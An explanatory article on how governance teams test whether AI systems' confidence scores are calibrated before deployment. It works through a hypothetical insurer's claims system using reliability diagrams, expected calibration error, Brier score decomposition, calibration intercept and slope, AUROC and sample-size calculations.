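# Measuring the Calibration of AI Systems in Deployment and Governance Reviews

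## What a pre-deployment review is and what calibration means

A pre-deployment review is an examination that an AI system must pass before an organisation puts it to use. A risk or governance team usually carries out the review, asking what the system is for, how well it performs and what could go wrong. Many AI systems attach a number to each output, such as 0.95, as the probability that the output is correct. Calibration is the agreement between those numbers and how often the outputs are correct. For example, of a thousand outputs marked 0.95, about 950 should be correct. A system can be accurate and still be poorly calibrated. Poor calibration matters because organisations often use the numbers to choose which outputs a person will check.

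A hypothetical insurer wants to settle household claims faster. Its proposed system reads the claim form, the policy and any invoices or photographs, then recommends paying or declining the claim. It also estimates the probability that its recommendation is right and the probability that the customer will dispute the outcome. The insurer has to review the system before it handles any live claims.

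### The stages of a review

Job titles vary between organisations, but the roles are much the same. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect in May 2027 and defines five roles. An owner coordinates work on the model and is responsible for its upkeep, a developer builds and documents it, a reviewer assesses it, an approver authorises its use, and a user relies on its outputs. The owner may also be the developer or the user, but the review must be independent of development.

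The owner starts by stating the intended use. At the insurer, the owner is the head of claims, who might write that the system will propose decisions on household claims under £5,000 and settle the clearest ones without a claims handler. Nobody can judge a test result without this statement, because an error rate that is tolerable for sorting post may be intolerable for refusing people money. The developers then supply their test results and any known limitations. Good tests use claims that were not used in training, including claims from a later period.

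Independent reviewers try to find what the developers missed. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance for US bank supervision, calls this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to spot a problem, the independence to stay objective and the standing to get something changed. The reviewers question the data and the assumptions, and may repeat tests or add their own. They also do outcomes analysis, comparing the system's outputs with what later happened. They report their findings and a recommendation to the approver, often a committee.

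The approver can do more than accept or reject a system. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) lists several options: permit a bounded use under monitoring, narrow the proposed use, ask for better evidence, or withhold reliance altogether. The insurer's committee might approve the system for water damage only, or require a handler to confirm every refusal. Monitoring follows approval, and a bad enough result sends the system back to the reviewers. The pattern is similar outside finance. Under the *AI use case impact assessment* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), government bodies must put a high-risk use under a board or a senior executive and review it at least every twelve months after deployment.

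Much of this assumes that the organisation built the system. If the insurer buys it, the vendor may withhold the code, the training data and the method. The Federal Reserve guidance makes clear that the buyer still has to validate the product. OSFI added advice on vendors' black-box models after institutions asked for it. With less to read, the reviewers depend more on testing the product on the insurer's own past claims, for which they already know the right answers. The vendor's results on other customers' claims cannot replace this test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that a finding should not carry over automatically to a different setting, customer base or use. Calibration is well suited to outside testing because the test needs only the system's scores and the outcomes.

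### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score is a system's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that an output is correct or that an event will happen. The insurer's system produces both kinds, such as 0.95 on a proposal to pay and 0.05 on the chance of a dispute. In Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, the documentation for a service that extracts data from forms and invoices, a score of 0.95 means that the prediction is likely correct 19 times out of 20. Microsoft suggests using the score to decide whether to accept a result automatically or send it to a person.

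Scores are calibrated at that level if outputs with that score are in fact correct 19 times out of 20. Similarly, if the insurer gathers 500 proposals scored 0.8 and finds 400 of them correct, the scores are calibrated at 0.8. If it finds 300 correct, they are too high. A system is overconfident if its scores are higher, on average, than the share of its outputs that are correct. Scores can also be too low. Rossum, which sells invoice-processing software, told customers in documentation for a now deprecated feature that its scores were generally a little pessimistic, and that they should run experiments on their own data.

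Calibration can only be judged over many answers. If a system gives an answer a score of 0.8 and the answer is wrong, that does not show the system is poorly calibrated, because one in five answers with that score should be wrong. Nor would a correct answer show that it is well calibrated. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes confidence, which is how likely a specific answer is to be correct, from calibration, which is how well the scores match observed correctness. To test calibration, a reviewer therefore needs a stock of cases with known outcomes, not just a few impressive demonstrations.

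### Two systems that are right 90% of the time

Suppose two vendors offer the insurer a system, and the reviewers run both on the same 1,000 past claims, for which senior staff have already determined the correct decision. Each system gets 900 right. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, so both have an accuracy of 90%, and reviewers who looked only at accuracy would rate them equally.

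System A gives every proposal a score of 0.90, and 90% of its proposals are correct. System B gives 0.975 to 800 proposals, of which 780 are correct, and 0.60 to the other 200, of which 120 are correct. Both are perfectly calibrated on these claims because the share of correct proposals at each score equals the score. They differ in discrimination, which is how well the scores rank correct outputs above incorrect ones. A handler who checks System B's 200 low-scoring proposals will find 80 of its 100 errors. System A's scores are all the same, so they can't help the handler choose which proposals to check, and 200 random checks would find about 20 errors.

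*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses a very similar pair of models. Both are right 90% of the time, but the better one flags its errors, and the paper calls this difference calibration. Strictly, flagging errors is discrimination, which a perfectly calibrated model can lack. By its own definition, the paper counts a model that always gives a score of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time as perfectly calibrated, although that model gives errors and correct answers the same score.

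A system can also discriminate well without being calibrated. Imagine that System B's vendor releases System C, a version that makes the same decisions but gives 0.99 where System B gave 0.975, and 0.96 where it gave 0.60. The proposals are still in the same order, so discrimination is unchanged. But if System C were calibrated, the 200 proposals given 0.96 would contain about 8 errors, and they actually contain 80.

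| System | Scores on 1,000 claims | Correct at each score | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 on all | 900 of 1,000 | 90% | Perfect | None |
| B | 0.975 on 800; 0.60 on 200 | 780 of 800; 120 of 200 | 90% | Perfect | Good |
| C | 0.99 on 800; 0.96 on 200 | 780 of 800; 120 of 200 | 90% | Overconfident | Good, same as B |

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more drastic example, using a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when that probability is at least 10%. Dividing every probability by 100 would not change the usual measure of ranking, but surgeons who followed the model would then advise even a woman at extremely high risk against the operation.

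Real systems fall between these cases. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a language model with a 25% error rate and strong calibration, whose right and wrong answers often had similar confidence scores. Withholding low-scoring answers until the error rate fell to 5% also withheld 52% of the correct answers. Some systems are both poorly calibrated and bad at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested 13 language models as judges of answers on four datasets. Their mean confidence was only 0.005 higher when the judgment was correct than when it was wrong. In 21 of the 52 pairings of model and dataset, mean confidence was higher when the judgment was wrong. Even among the cases with the most reliable reference labels, 38% of the judgments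 with a confidence of 0.9 or more were wrong.

### Where a review depends on calibration

The simplest case is a decision threshold, the confidence score above which an organisation acts on an output without a human check. Suppose a check costs the insurer £20, an undetected wrong decision costs £400, and checks catch every error. Skipping the check is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of error is below 20/400, or 5%, so the threshold should be 0.95. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) gives the general rule that, with calibrated scores, one can compute the expected cost of each action directly from the score and derive the threshold from the costs.

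System A's scores all fall below this threshold, so handlers check all 1,000 claims for £20,000. That is expensive, but it is the right choice given the information in System A's scores. With System B, they check 200 claims for £4,000 and miss 20 errors, which cost £8,000, for a total of £12,000. System C's scores are all above 0.95, so handlers check none of the claims, and 100 errors cost £40,000. Moving the threshold to 0.97 would fix this completely, but only someone who had compared the scores with outcomes would know to move it.

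Vendors invite customers to read a confidence threshold as a limit on the error rate. Rossum set its default threshold at 0.975 and explained that automatically exported documents should then have an error rate of at most 2.5%. Even with perfect calibration, that limit applies to each field, and a document has many fields. If ten fields each scored exactly 0.975 and their errors were independent, about 22% of such documents would contain at least one error.

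*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows what can happen when nobody has established what a model's confidence score means. Yorke had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, using eight set-ups with accuracies between 68.2% and 70.3%. A rule that flagged any output scoring below 0.99 for human review caught between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the set-up. In the default set-up it flagged 36.0%, and accuracy on the rest rose from 69.6% to 83.6%. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule flagged almost nothing, and accuracy on the rest barely improved. Yorke took the score from the probability of a single word fragment, which in the step-by-step set-up may have come before the final answer, so her result is weak evidence about whether reasoning makes models more confident. It is good evidence that a threshold copied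 from one set-up to another can stop working even when overall accuracy hardly changes.

An organisation can also choose a confidence threshold by comparing several on examples with known answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) chose 0.62 this way in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They accepted an AI fact-checker's rating when its confidence was above 0.62 and left the other cases to people. This was 89.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. They credit this result partly to the AI's fairly well-calibrated confidence, but the method would also work with uncalibrated scores, as long as ratings with higher scores were more likely to be correct.

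Confidence scores can order a review queue without being calibrated. Box, which sells document storage and processing, suggests that developers use them to put the least certain extractions first in line for review. Only the order of the scores matters for this, so System C produces the same queue as System B. Calibration matters when a manager decides how much of the queue is worth reviewing, or merges the queues of two systems. In a merged queue, System A's proposals at 0.90, of which one in ten are wrong, would come before System C's at 0.96, of which four in ten are wrong.

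Insurers use the probabilities themselves to set prices and reserves. Suppose the system gives each of 2,000 open claims a 0.05 probability of a dispute, and a dispute costs £3,000. The insurer expects 100 disputes and sets aside £300,000. If 8% of the customers dispute the outcome, it needs £480,000, and ranking the claims well does not make up the difference. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, likewise notes that a model can discriminate perfectly between patients while its probabilities are uniformly too high or too low, which will mislead anyone making a decision that depends on absolute risk.

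Calibration also matters to the person who sees a score and decides whether to look closer. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge, over 50 rounds, whether an AI's answer was right, based only on its confidence score. Those who had an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. So people can learn to discount inflated scores, but these participants found out after every round whether they had been right, while a claims handler may not hear about a wrongful refusal for months, if ever.

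Calibration matters little when no decision depends on the score. The usual example is a process in which a person checks every output. If handlers decide each claim from the file, System C's inflated scores do no harm unless the handlers can see them. Jain and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence relied on it too much, whereas search results and evidence alone led to more appropriate trust. The result does not isolate the effect of the confidence score, because the verdict and explanation appeared with it. Still, an insurer that wants to skip the calibration test because a person checks every claim should at least hide the scores from the handlers.

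## How calibration is measured

Systems A, B and C had scores simple enough to judge by eye. Real results are messier, and reviewers can summarize them with several measures. Suppose the insurer's reviewers test a proposed claims system on 1,000 past claims whose correct decisions are known. To keep the arithmetic short, the system in this example gives only three different confidence scores.

| Confidence score | Proposals | Correct | Share correct | Score minus share correct |
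|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 430 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Average 0.81 | 1,000 | 750 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

For each claim, the reviewers record the score and whether the proposal was correct. To test the dispute probabilities, they would instead record whether the customer disputed the outcome. A system that chooses between several options, such as pay, decline or refer, may score each of them. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) distinguishes calibration of the chosen option's score from calibration of all the options' scores. The chosen option's score can be well calibrated when the full set is not, which matters if anyone uses the second-highest score.

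### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots this table. The horizontal axis is the confidence score, the vertical axis is the share of outputs that proved correct, and a diagonal line marks where the two are equal. The proposals scored 0.55 are on the diagonal, those scored 0.75 are slightly below it at 0.70, and those scored 0.95 are further below it at 0.86. Points below the diagonal indicate that the scores are too high, and points above it that they are too low. This system's scores are accurate at the bottom of their range but too high at the top, where the insurer would settle claims without checking them.

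Most systems give hundreds of different scores, so reviewers first sort the outputs into groups, usually called bins. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* describes the usual method for hospital readmissions, which is to divide the patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk and then plot each group's average prediction against the share who were readmitted.

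A point based on five claims looks the same as a point based on 500, so a good diagram also shows how much evidence supports each point. *An interpretable machine learning model for MRI-based morphological classification*, a study of slipped discs, printed the number of patients beside each of its five points and drew a 95% confidence interval through each one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) adds a cross at the average confidence and average accuracy, which would be 0.81 and 0.75 for the claims system. It also draws two histograms of scores along the bottom, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. For the claims system, the second would show that 70 of the 250 wrong proposals had the top score.

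### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each group, take the gap between the average score and the share correct, ignore its sign, multiply it by the group's share of all outputs, and add up the results:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.06

On average, then, a score is six percentage points away from the share of correct proposals in its group. The ECE is probably popular partly because it is easy to explain to a committee. But Famiglini, Campagner and Cabitza (2023) point out in *Towards a Rigorous Calibration Assessment Framework* that it discards the direction of the errors and their place on the scale. They propose separate indices for overconfident and underconfident groups, plus one for each region of the scale. A simpler remedy is to report the average score minus the accuracy alongside the ECE. For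 the claims system, this difference is 0.81 − 0.75 = 0.06, the same as the ECE, because no group's scores are too low. If some groups' scores were too high and others too low, the difference would be smaller than the ECE.

A system can also easily get a low ECE when its scores don't distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones. Suppose a system makes the same 1,000 proposals and, like System A, gives them all a single score, in this case 0.75. All the proposals fall into one group, 75% of them are correct, and the ECE is zero. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns about a similar case, in which a very accurate model gives uniformly high scores. A model that is right 97% of the time and always gives a score of 0.99 has an ECE of only 0.02.

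### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, with a correct output coded as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. A correct proposal at 0.95 adds 0.05², or 0.0025, and a wrong one adds 0.95², or 0.9025, so one confident error costs as much as 361 confident successes. The totals for the claims system are:

- at 0.95: 430 × 0.0025 + 70 × 0.9025 = 64.25
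- at 0.75: 210 × 0.0625 + 90 × 0.5625 = 63.75
- at 0.55: 110 × 0.2025 + 90 × 0.3025 = 49.50

These add up to 177.5, and dividing by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.1775.

That figure mixes calibration with other things, but a little algebra separates them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the steps. Take a group with score *p* in which a share *q* of the outputs is correct. Its average squared error is

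*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right is the squared gap between the score and the share correct. The second is the error that would remain even if the score were exactly right, because a group that is 86% correct still contains wrong answers that nobody can pick out by score. Averaged over the three groups, the first term is 0.0048 and the second is 0.1727. The second term splits again into the error of a system that gives every output the same, correct, average score, less the improvement from telling the groups apart. The result is

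Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.0048 − 0.0148 + 0.1875 = 0.1775

Reliability, the calibration part, is 0.5 × 0.09² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0² = 0.0048. Despite the name, lower reliability is better, and zero means perfect calibration.

Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy of 0.75. The shares correct are 0.86, 0.70 and 0.55, so resolution is 0.5 × 0.11² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.0148. A higher value is better, so the formula subtracts it. The 200 proposals at 0.55 contribute more than half of it, because their accuracy differs most from the average.

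Uncertainty about correctness is the share correct times the share wrong, here 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so it depends on the system's own accuracy. For an event such as a dispute, uncertainty depends only on the base rate, which no system can change.

The system that always gives 0.75 has a reliability and a resolution of zero, so its Brier score is 0.1875. The claims system does better, at 0.1775, although its ECE is worse. Its scores are inflated, but the information they carry lowers the Brier score by more than the inflation raises it. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses the same comparison as a test of a useful forecast, whose resolution should be larger than its reliability.

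#### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The algebra above shows that the Brier score is strictly proper, because the forecaster cannot change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*. For the group that is 86% correct, a confidence score of either 0.95 or 0.77 adds 0.0081 to the expected Brier score.

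Some plausible rules lack this property. Suppose the insurer judged vendors on the average absolute difference between score and outcome, without squaring it. For the same group, a score of 0.86 would give an average difference of 0.86 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.86 ≈ 0.24. A score of 1 would give 0.14, because the difference would be 0 for the 86% that are correct and 1 for the other 14%. A vendor could therefore improve its result by claiming certainty.

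ECE does not penalize honest probabilities in this way. With enough data, the true probabilities have an ECE of zero, but so does a constant score equal to the overall accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues call measures with this weakness "semi-proper", meaning that the correct probabilities achieve the best possible value but other predictions can too.

#### Reading a Brier score

A Brier score has no natural pass mark. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated perfect predictions, in which each patient's prediction equalled that patient's true risk. The median Brier score was 0.168 for one distribution of risks and 0.054 for another, in which most outcomes were easier to predict. Overstating every patient's risk by ten percentage points in the second population raised the score only to 0.064, which is still far better than the perfect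 predictions scored in the first. Comparisons between Brier scores therefore make sense only on the same cases, or at least on the same kind of cases.

Squaring also makes ordinary miscalibration look small. In the claims data, gaps of nine points on half of all proposals and five points on another 300 account for 0.0048 of the Brier score of 0.1775. Correcting these gaps would lower the score by less than 3%. Reviewers assessing calibration should therefore ask for the reliability term or the diagram as well as the total score.

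ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, show how a total can mislead. They asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and ranked them by Brier score, describing lower scores as better calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. But Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, and a model with that accuracy could have scored 0.143 just by giving 0.827 every time. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly, for which the equivalent figure is 0.208. Gemini's varying confidence therefore improved its score by 0.040, and the volunteer's by 0.103. Their totals are almost equal because Gemini knew more answers and the volunteer had a better idea of which answers were right. The benchmark's baseline of 0.1875, for a guesser who gives a confidence of 0.25 on four-option questions, does not reveal this, since an accurate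 model can beat it without varying its confidence at all.

### How bins and small samples distort ECE

The claims system has three scores and three obvious groups. With hundreds of different scores, someone has to decide where the groups begin and end, and the decision can change the result.

A different system might give 0.95 to 500 proposals, of which 430 are correct, and 0.85 to another 500, of which 470 are correct. The first group's scores are nine points too high, and the second group's are nine points too low. If the reviewers use ten bins of equal width, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.09. With five bins, both groups fall into the bin from 0.8 to 1.0, where the average score is 0.90 and 900 of the 1,000 proposals are correct, so the ECE is zero.

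Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, merging scores into bins never increases the measured calibration error and can hide nearly all of it. They also measured the effect on an image classifier whose scores had already been recalibrated. Its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with the customary 15 bins, but was at least twice as high with finer bins. Their main measure is the square root of the average squared gap, but they report similar findings for ECE.

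Bin edges also cause problems when scores cluster. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked the language model GPT-5.2 to give its confidence from 0 to 100, and most of the scores were at a few values such as 90, 95 and 100. Moving from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value, although the answers and scores were the same. This change is modest, but it could decide whether a system passes a fixed limit.

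Finer bins hide fewer errors in this way, but they hold fewer cases each, and chance alone can make a small bin look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 20 proposals a score of 0.75, the expected number correct is 15, but chance will often produce 13 or 17. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated system with the same scores as the claims system would have an average ECE of about 0.015 in tests on 1,000 claims and about 0.05 in tests on 100. An ECE of 0.06 is therefore strong evidence of miscalibration in the larger test but hardly any in the smaller one.

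*The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew 100 random subsets of each of several sizes from 771 test items and calculated a language model's expected calibration error (ECE) on each subset. ECE varied much more between subsets of 50 than between subsets of 500. More variation is expected in smaller samples, but part of the difference arose because two subsets of 500 drawn from 771 items share about two-thirds of their items.

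The chance gaps can be corrected for, at least in squared calibration error, which is the reliability term of the Brier score. The correction, which Kumar and colleagues took from weather forecasting, subtracts *q*(1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1) from each group's squared gap, where *n* is the number of cases in the group, and then averages as before. For the claims system, this lowers the reliability term from 0.0048 to 0.0042. On 100 claims with the same proportions, the correction would be 0.0060, which is larger than the measured error. The estimate would then fall below zero, a sign that 100 claims are too few for this measure. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the number of cases needed for the corrected estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than the number itself, so with many bins it needs far less data than the uncorrected estimate.

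Researchers have proposed rules for choosing the bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) sorts the outputs by score and cuts them into groups of equal size, so that no bin is nearly empty. It sets the number of bins from the logarithm of the sample size, which gives 11 for 1,000 items. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias disappears in large samples only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases, and cites a proposal to use the cube root. None of these rules suits the claims system, because equal groups would split the 500 proposals at 0.95 arbitrarily. When a system gives only a few distinct scores, each score can be its own bin. The reviewers should fix the rule before they see the results, since otherwise they or the vendor could pick the number of bins that gives the best ECE.

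### Smoothed measures

The problem with bins comes partly from ECE itself. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, one that always succeeds and one that always fails. A system that gives 0.5 to both is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. If it gives 0.501 to the successes and 0.499 to the failures, the ECE jumps to 0.499, though nobody using the scores would notice the change. With equal-width bins, the ECE of the second system is either zero or about one half, depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

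They suggest instead measuring how far the scores would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In the example this distance is 0.001. If bins are used, they recommend shifting the boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result. This gives an upper limit on the distance, but a loose one, because ten bins would add 0.1 to a claims system's ECE of 0.06.

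*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) measures calibration without bins. At each point on the scale from 0 to 1, the method averages the difference between outcome and score across all outputs, giving the most weight to outputs with nearby scores. It then averages the absolute values of these smoothed differences along the scale, giving more weight to regions with more outputs. A setting called the bandwidth determines how quickly the weight falls with distance in the first step. A wider bandwidth never increases the result, so exactly one bandwidth equals the result it produces. The method uses that bandwidth, which leaves the reviewer no settings to choose.

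For the claims system, SmoothECE is 0.06, the same as ECE, because no group's scores are too low and smoothing therefore cancels no errors. For the system whose scores of 0.95 were too high and whose scores of 0.85 were too low, SmoothECE is about 0.056, whereas binned ECE was either 0 or 0.09, depending on where the bins ended. Opposite errors at nearby scores still partly cancel in SmoothECE, but the amount does not depend on bin boundaries.

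Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that their measure, SmoothECE, places upper and lower bounds on the distance from calibration, but the bounds are wide. A SmoothECE of 0.06 is compatible with a distance anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.12. Their software also draws a smoothed reliability diagram, with a continuous curve instead of separate points and a shaded band for sampling error. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that this diagram doesn't show how informative the scores are, which made it hard to choose between two recalibration methods. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), a different measure with a fixed bandwidth is also called Smooth ECE, so a report should specify which one it used.

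### Calibration intercept and slope

Medical statisticians often describe miscalibration with two numbers that show what kind of error the scores contain. Both use log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 19, or 2.94. One then fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

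log-odds of being correct = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the score

With perfect calibration, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. The calibration intercept is the estimate of *a* with *b* fixed at 1, and it shows whether the scores are too high or too low overall. The calibration slope is the estimate of *b* when *a* is estimated too. *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* estimated its slopes with this regression.

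For the claims system, the intercept is −0.43 and the slope is 0.58. According to *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), a negative intercept suggests overestimation, and a slope below 1 suggests that the predictions are too extreme. Subtracting 0.43 from the log-odds of every score would correct only the general overestimate. The scores would become 0.93, 0.66 and 0.44, while the shares correct are 0.86, 0.70 and 0.55. The top score would still be too high, and the bottom one would now be too low. A slope below 1 means that the scores also need to move closer together.

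These numbers are easy to misread. By the usual convention, a negative intercept means that a model overestimates risk. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* tested a model on 160 women, reported an intercept of −1.83 and a slope of 0.56, and took the negative intercept as evidence that the model underestimated risk. The study's other figures indicate overestimation. The ECE was 0.341, and 14.7% of the women had gestational diabetes. ECE cannot exceed the average prediction plus the base rate, so the average prediction must have been at least 0.19, which is higher than the base rate. A reliability diagram, or the average prediction reported beside the base rate, would make the direction of the error clear.

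The slope alone can also look perfect when the scores are wrong. Suppose the three groups of proposals had contained 463, 198 and 89 correct ones, instead of 430, 210 and 110. The total would still be 750 and the ECE 0.06, but the slope would be almost exactly 1, because every score would be too high by about the same amount on the log-odds scale. The largest gap would be at 0.55, where it matters less to an insurer that settles only high-scoring claims. *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018) found that 30 of 40 papers that used the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

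An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not guarantee a good diagram, because errors in the middle of the scale can offset each other. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) therefore rank the tests by how demanding they are. The weakest test compares the average prediction with the base rate, the next checks the intercept and slope, and the third examines the full curve. The strictest would require perfect calibration for every possible combination of a patient's characteristics, which they call utopian. Differences between types of case need separate tests.

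### Measures of ranking

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5. Vendors often report the AUROC, and reviewers sometimes take it for evidence that the scores are trustworthy, but it does not measure calibration.

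The claims system has 750 correct and 250 wrong proposals, which make 187,500 pairs of one correct and one wrong proposal. The correct proposal has the higher score in 96,300 pairs, and another 58,900 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (96,300 + 29,450) / 187,500 = 0.67, which is better than chance (0.5) but far from good.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the vendor replaced 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 with 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the AUROC would still be 0.67, but the ECE would rise from 0.06 to 0.233. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes two models of heart disease risk that were tested on two million patients in the United Kingdom. Their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. A buyer who chose by AUROC would have picked NICE Framingham, but it overestimated the risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. With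 treatment offered at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

An accuracy-rejection curve shows how a system's accuracy changes as a person takes over the outputs with the lowest scores. The horizontal axis is the share of outputs withheld, and the vertical axis is the accuracy of the rest. For the claims system, the curve starts at 75%, with nothing withheld. Withholding the 200 proposals scored at 0.55 leaves 640 correct out of 800, or 80%. Withholding the 300 scored at 0.75 as well leaves 430 correct out of 500, or 86%.

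This curve helps a manager decide how many claims handlers to hire. It uses real outcomes, so inflated scores cannot distort it, but for the same reason it does not measure calibration. The version with scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 has the same curve. The curve also shows that no threshold on these scores will make the unchecked proposals 95% accurate. The system's score of 0.95 suggests otherwise, and only comparing scores with outcomes would reveal the discrepancy.

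### How many cases a test needs

Every share in the claims table is an estimate from a sample. If the insurer tested another 500 proposals with a score of 0.95, it would probably not find exactly 430 correct. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. If the insurer repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

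For 430 correct out of 500, the interval is about 0.83 to 0.89. This is well below 0.95, so the reviewers can be confident that the top score is too high. If they had tested only 20 such proposals and found 17 correct, the share would have been similar, at 0.85, but the exact interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.97. That result is consistent with a true rate of 0.95, but also with one of 0.65, which would make the top score badly overconfident. A system that is right 95% of the time will get 17 or fewer out of 20 about once in every 13 tests.

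The results for the other two groups are less certain than they look in the table. The interval for 210 out of 300 is about 0.65 to 0.75, with the score of 0.75 at its upper edge, so it is unclear whether that score is too high. The interval for 110 out of 200 is about 0.48 to 0.62. The perfect match at 0.55 is partly luck, and the true rate could be several points higher or lower.

The margin of error for a rate *q* measured over *n* cases is roughly 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). To estimate a true rate of 0.95 to within three percentage points, the reviewers need about 200 proposals with that score, and for a true rate of 0.55 they need about 1,060. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The formula is unreliable in small samples with rates near 0 or 1. For 17 out of 20, for example, it gives an upper limit above 1. Exact intervals avoid this, and so do Wilson intervals, which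 the slipped-disc study used. The Jeffreys test for banks' credit models compares predicted and observed rates in a similar way.

Extra runs cannot always replace extra cases. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula to decide how many times to ask a model each question, and settles on 100. Repeated runs show how reliably the model answers a particular question, but running one claim 100 times provides very little evidence about other claims. Claims can also be so similar that they add little new evidence. If 300 of the 500 top-scoring claims came from a single storm, an error in how the system reads storm damage could affect all 300, and the true margin of error would be larger than the formula gives.

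Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a full calibration curve. The claims test meets this, with 750 correct proposals and 250 wrong ones. Testing the dispute probabilities would be harder, because if 5% of customers dispute the outcome, the insurer needs about 4,000 closed claims to observe 200 disputes. For smaller samples, Van Calster and colleagues consider it reasonable to report only the intercept and slope.

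Checking many groups makes a false alarm more likely. If a perfectly calibrated system has ten groups of scores and reviewers calculate a 95% interval for each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one interval will exclude the correct value. One stray point is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, while a run of points on the same side of the diagonal is much stronger evidence. The older Hosmer–Lemeshow test combines all the groups into a single *P* value. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because the *P* value doesn't show the size or direction of the miscalibration, and the test often misses real problems.

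### Why one number is not enough

The table below compares the measures on the same 1,000 proposals, of which 750 are correct. Only the scores change from row to row.

| Scores for the three groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 (the claims system) | 0.06 | 0.1775 | 0.67 | −0.43 | 0.58 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 | 0 | None |
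| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.233 | 0.240 | 0.67 | −3.0 | 1.4 |
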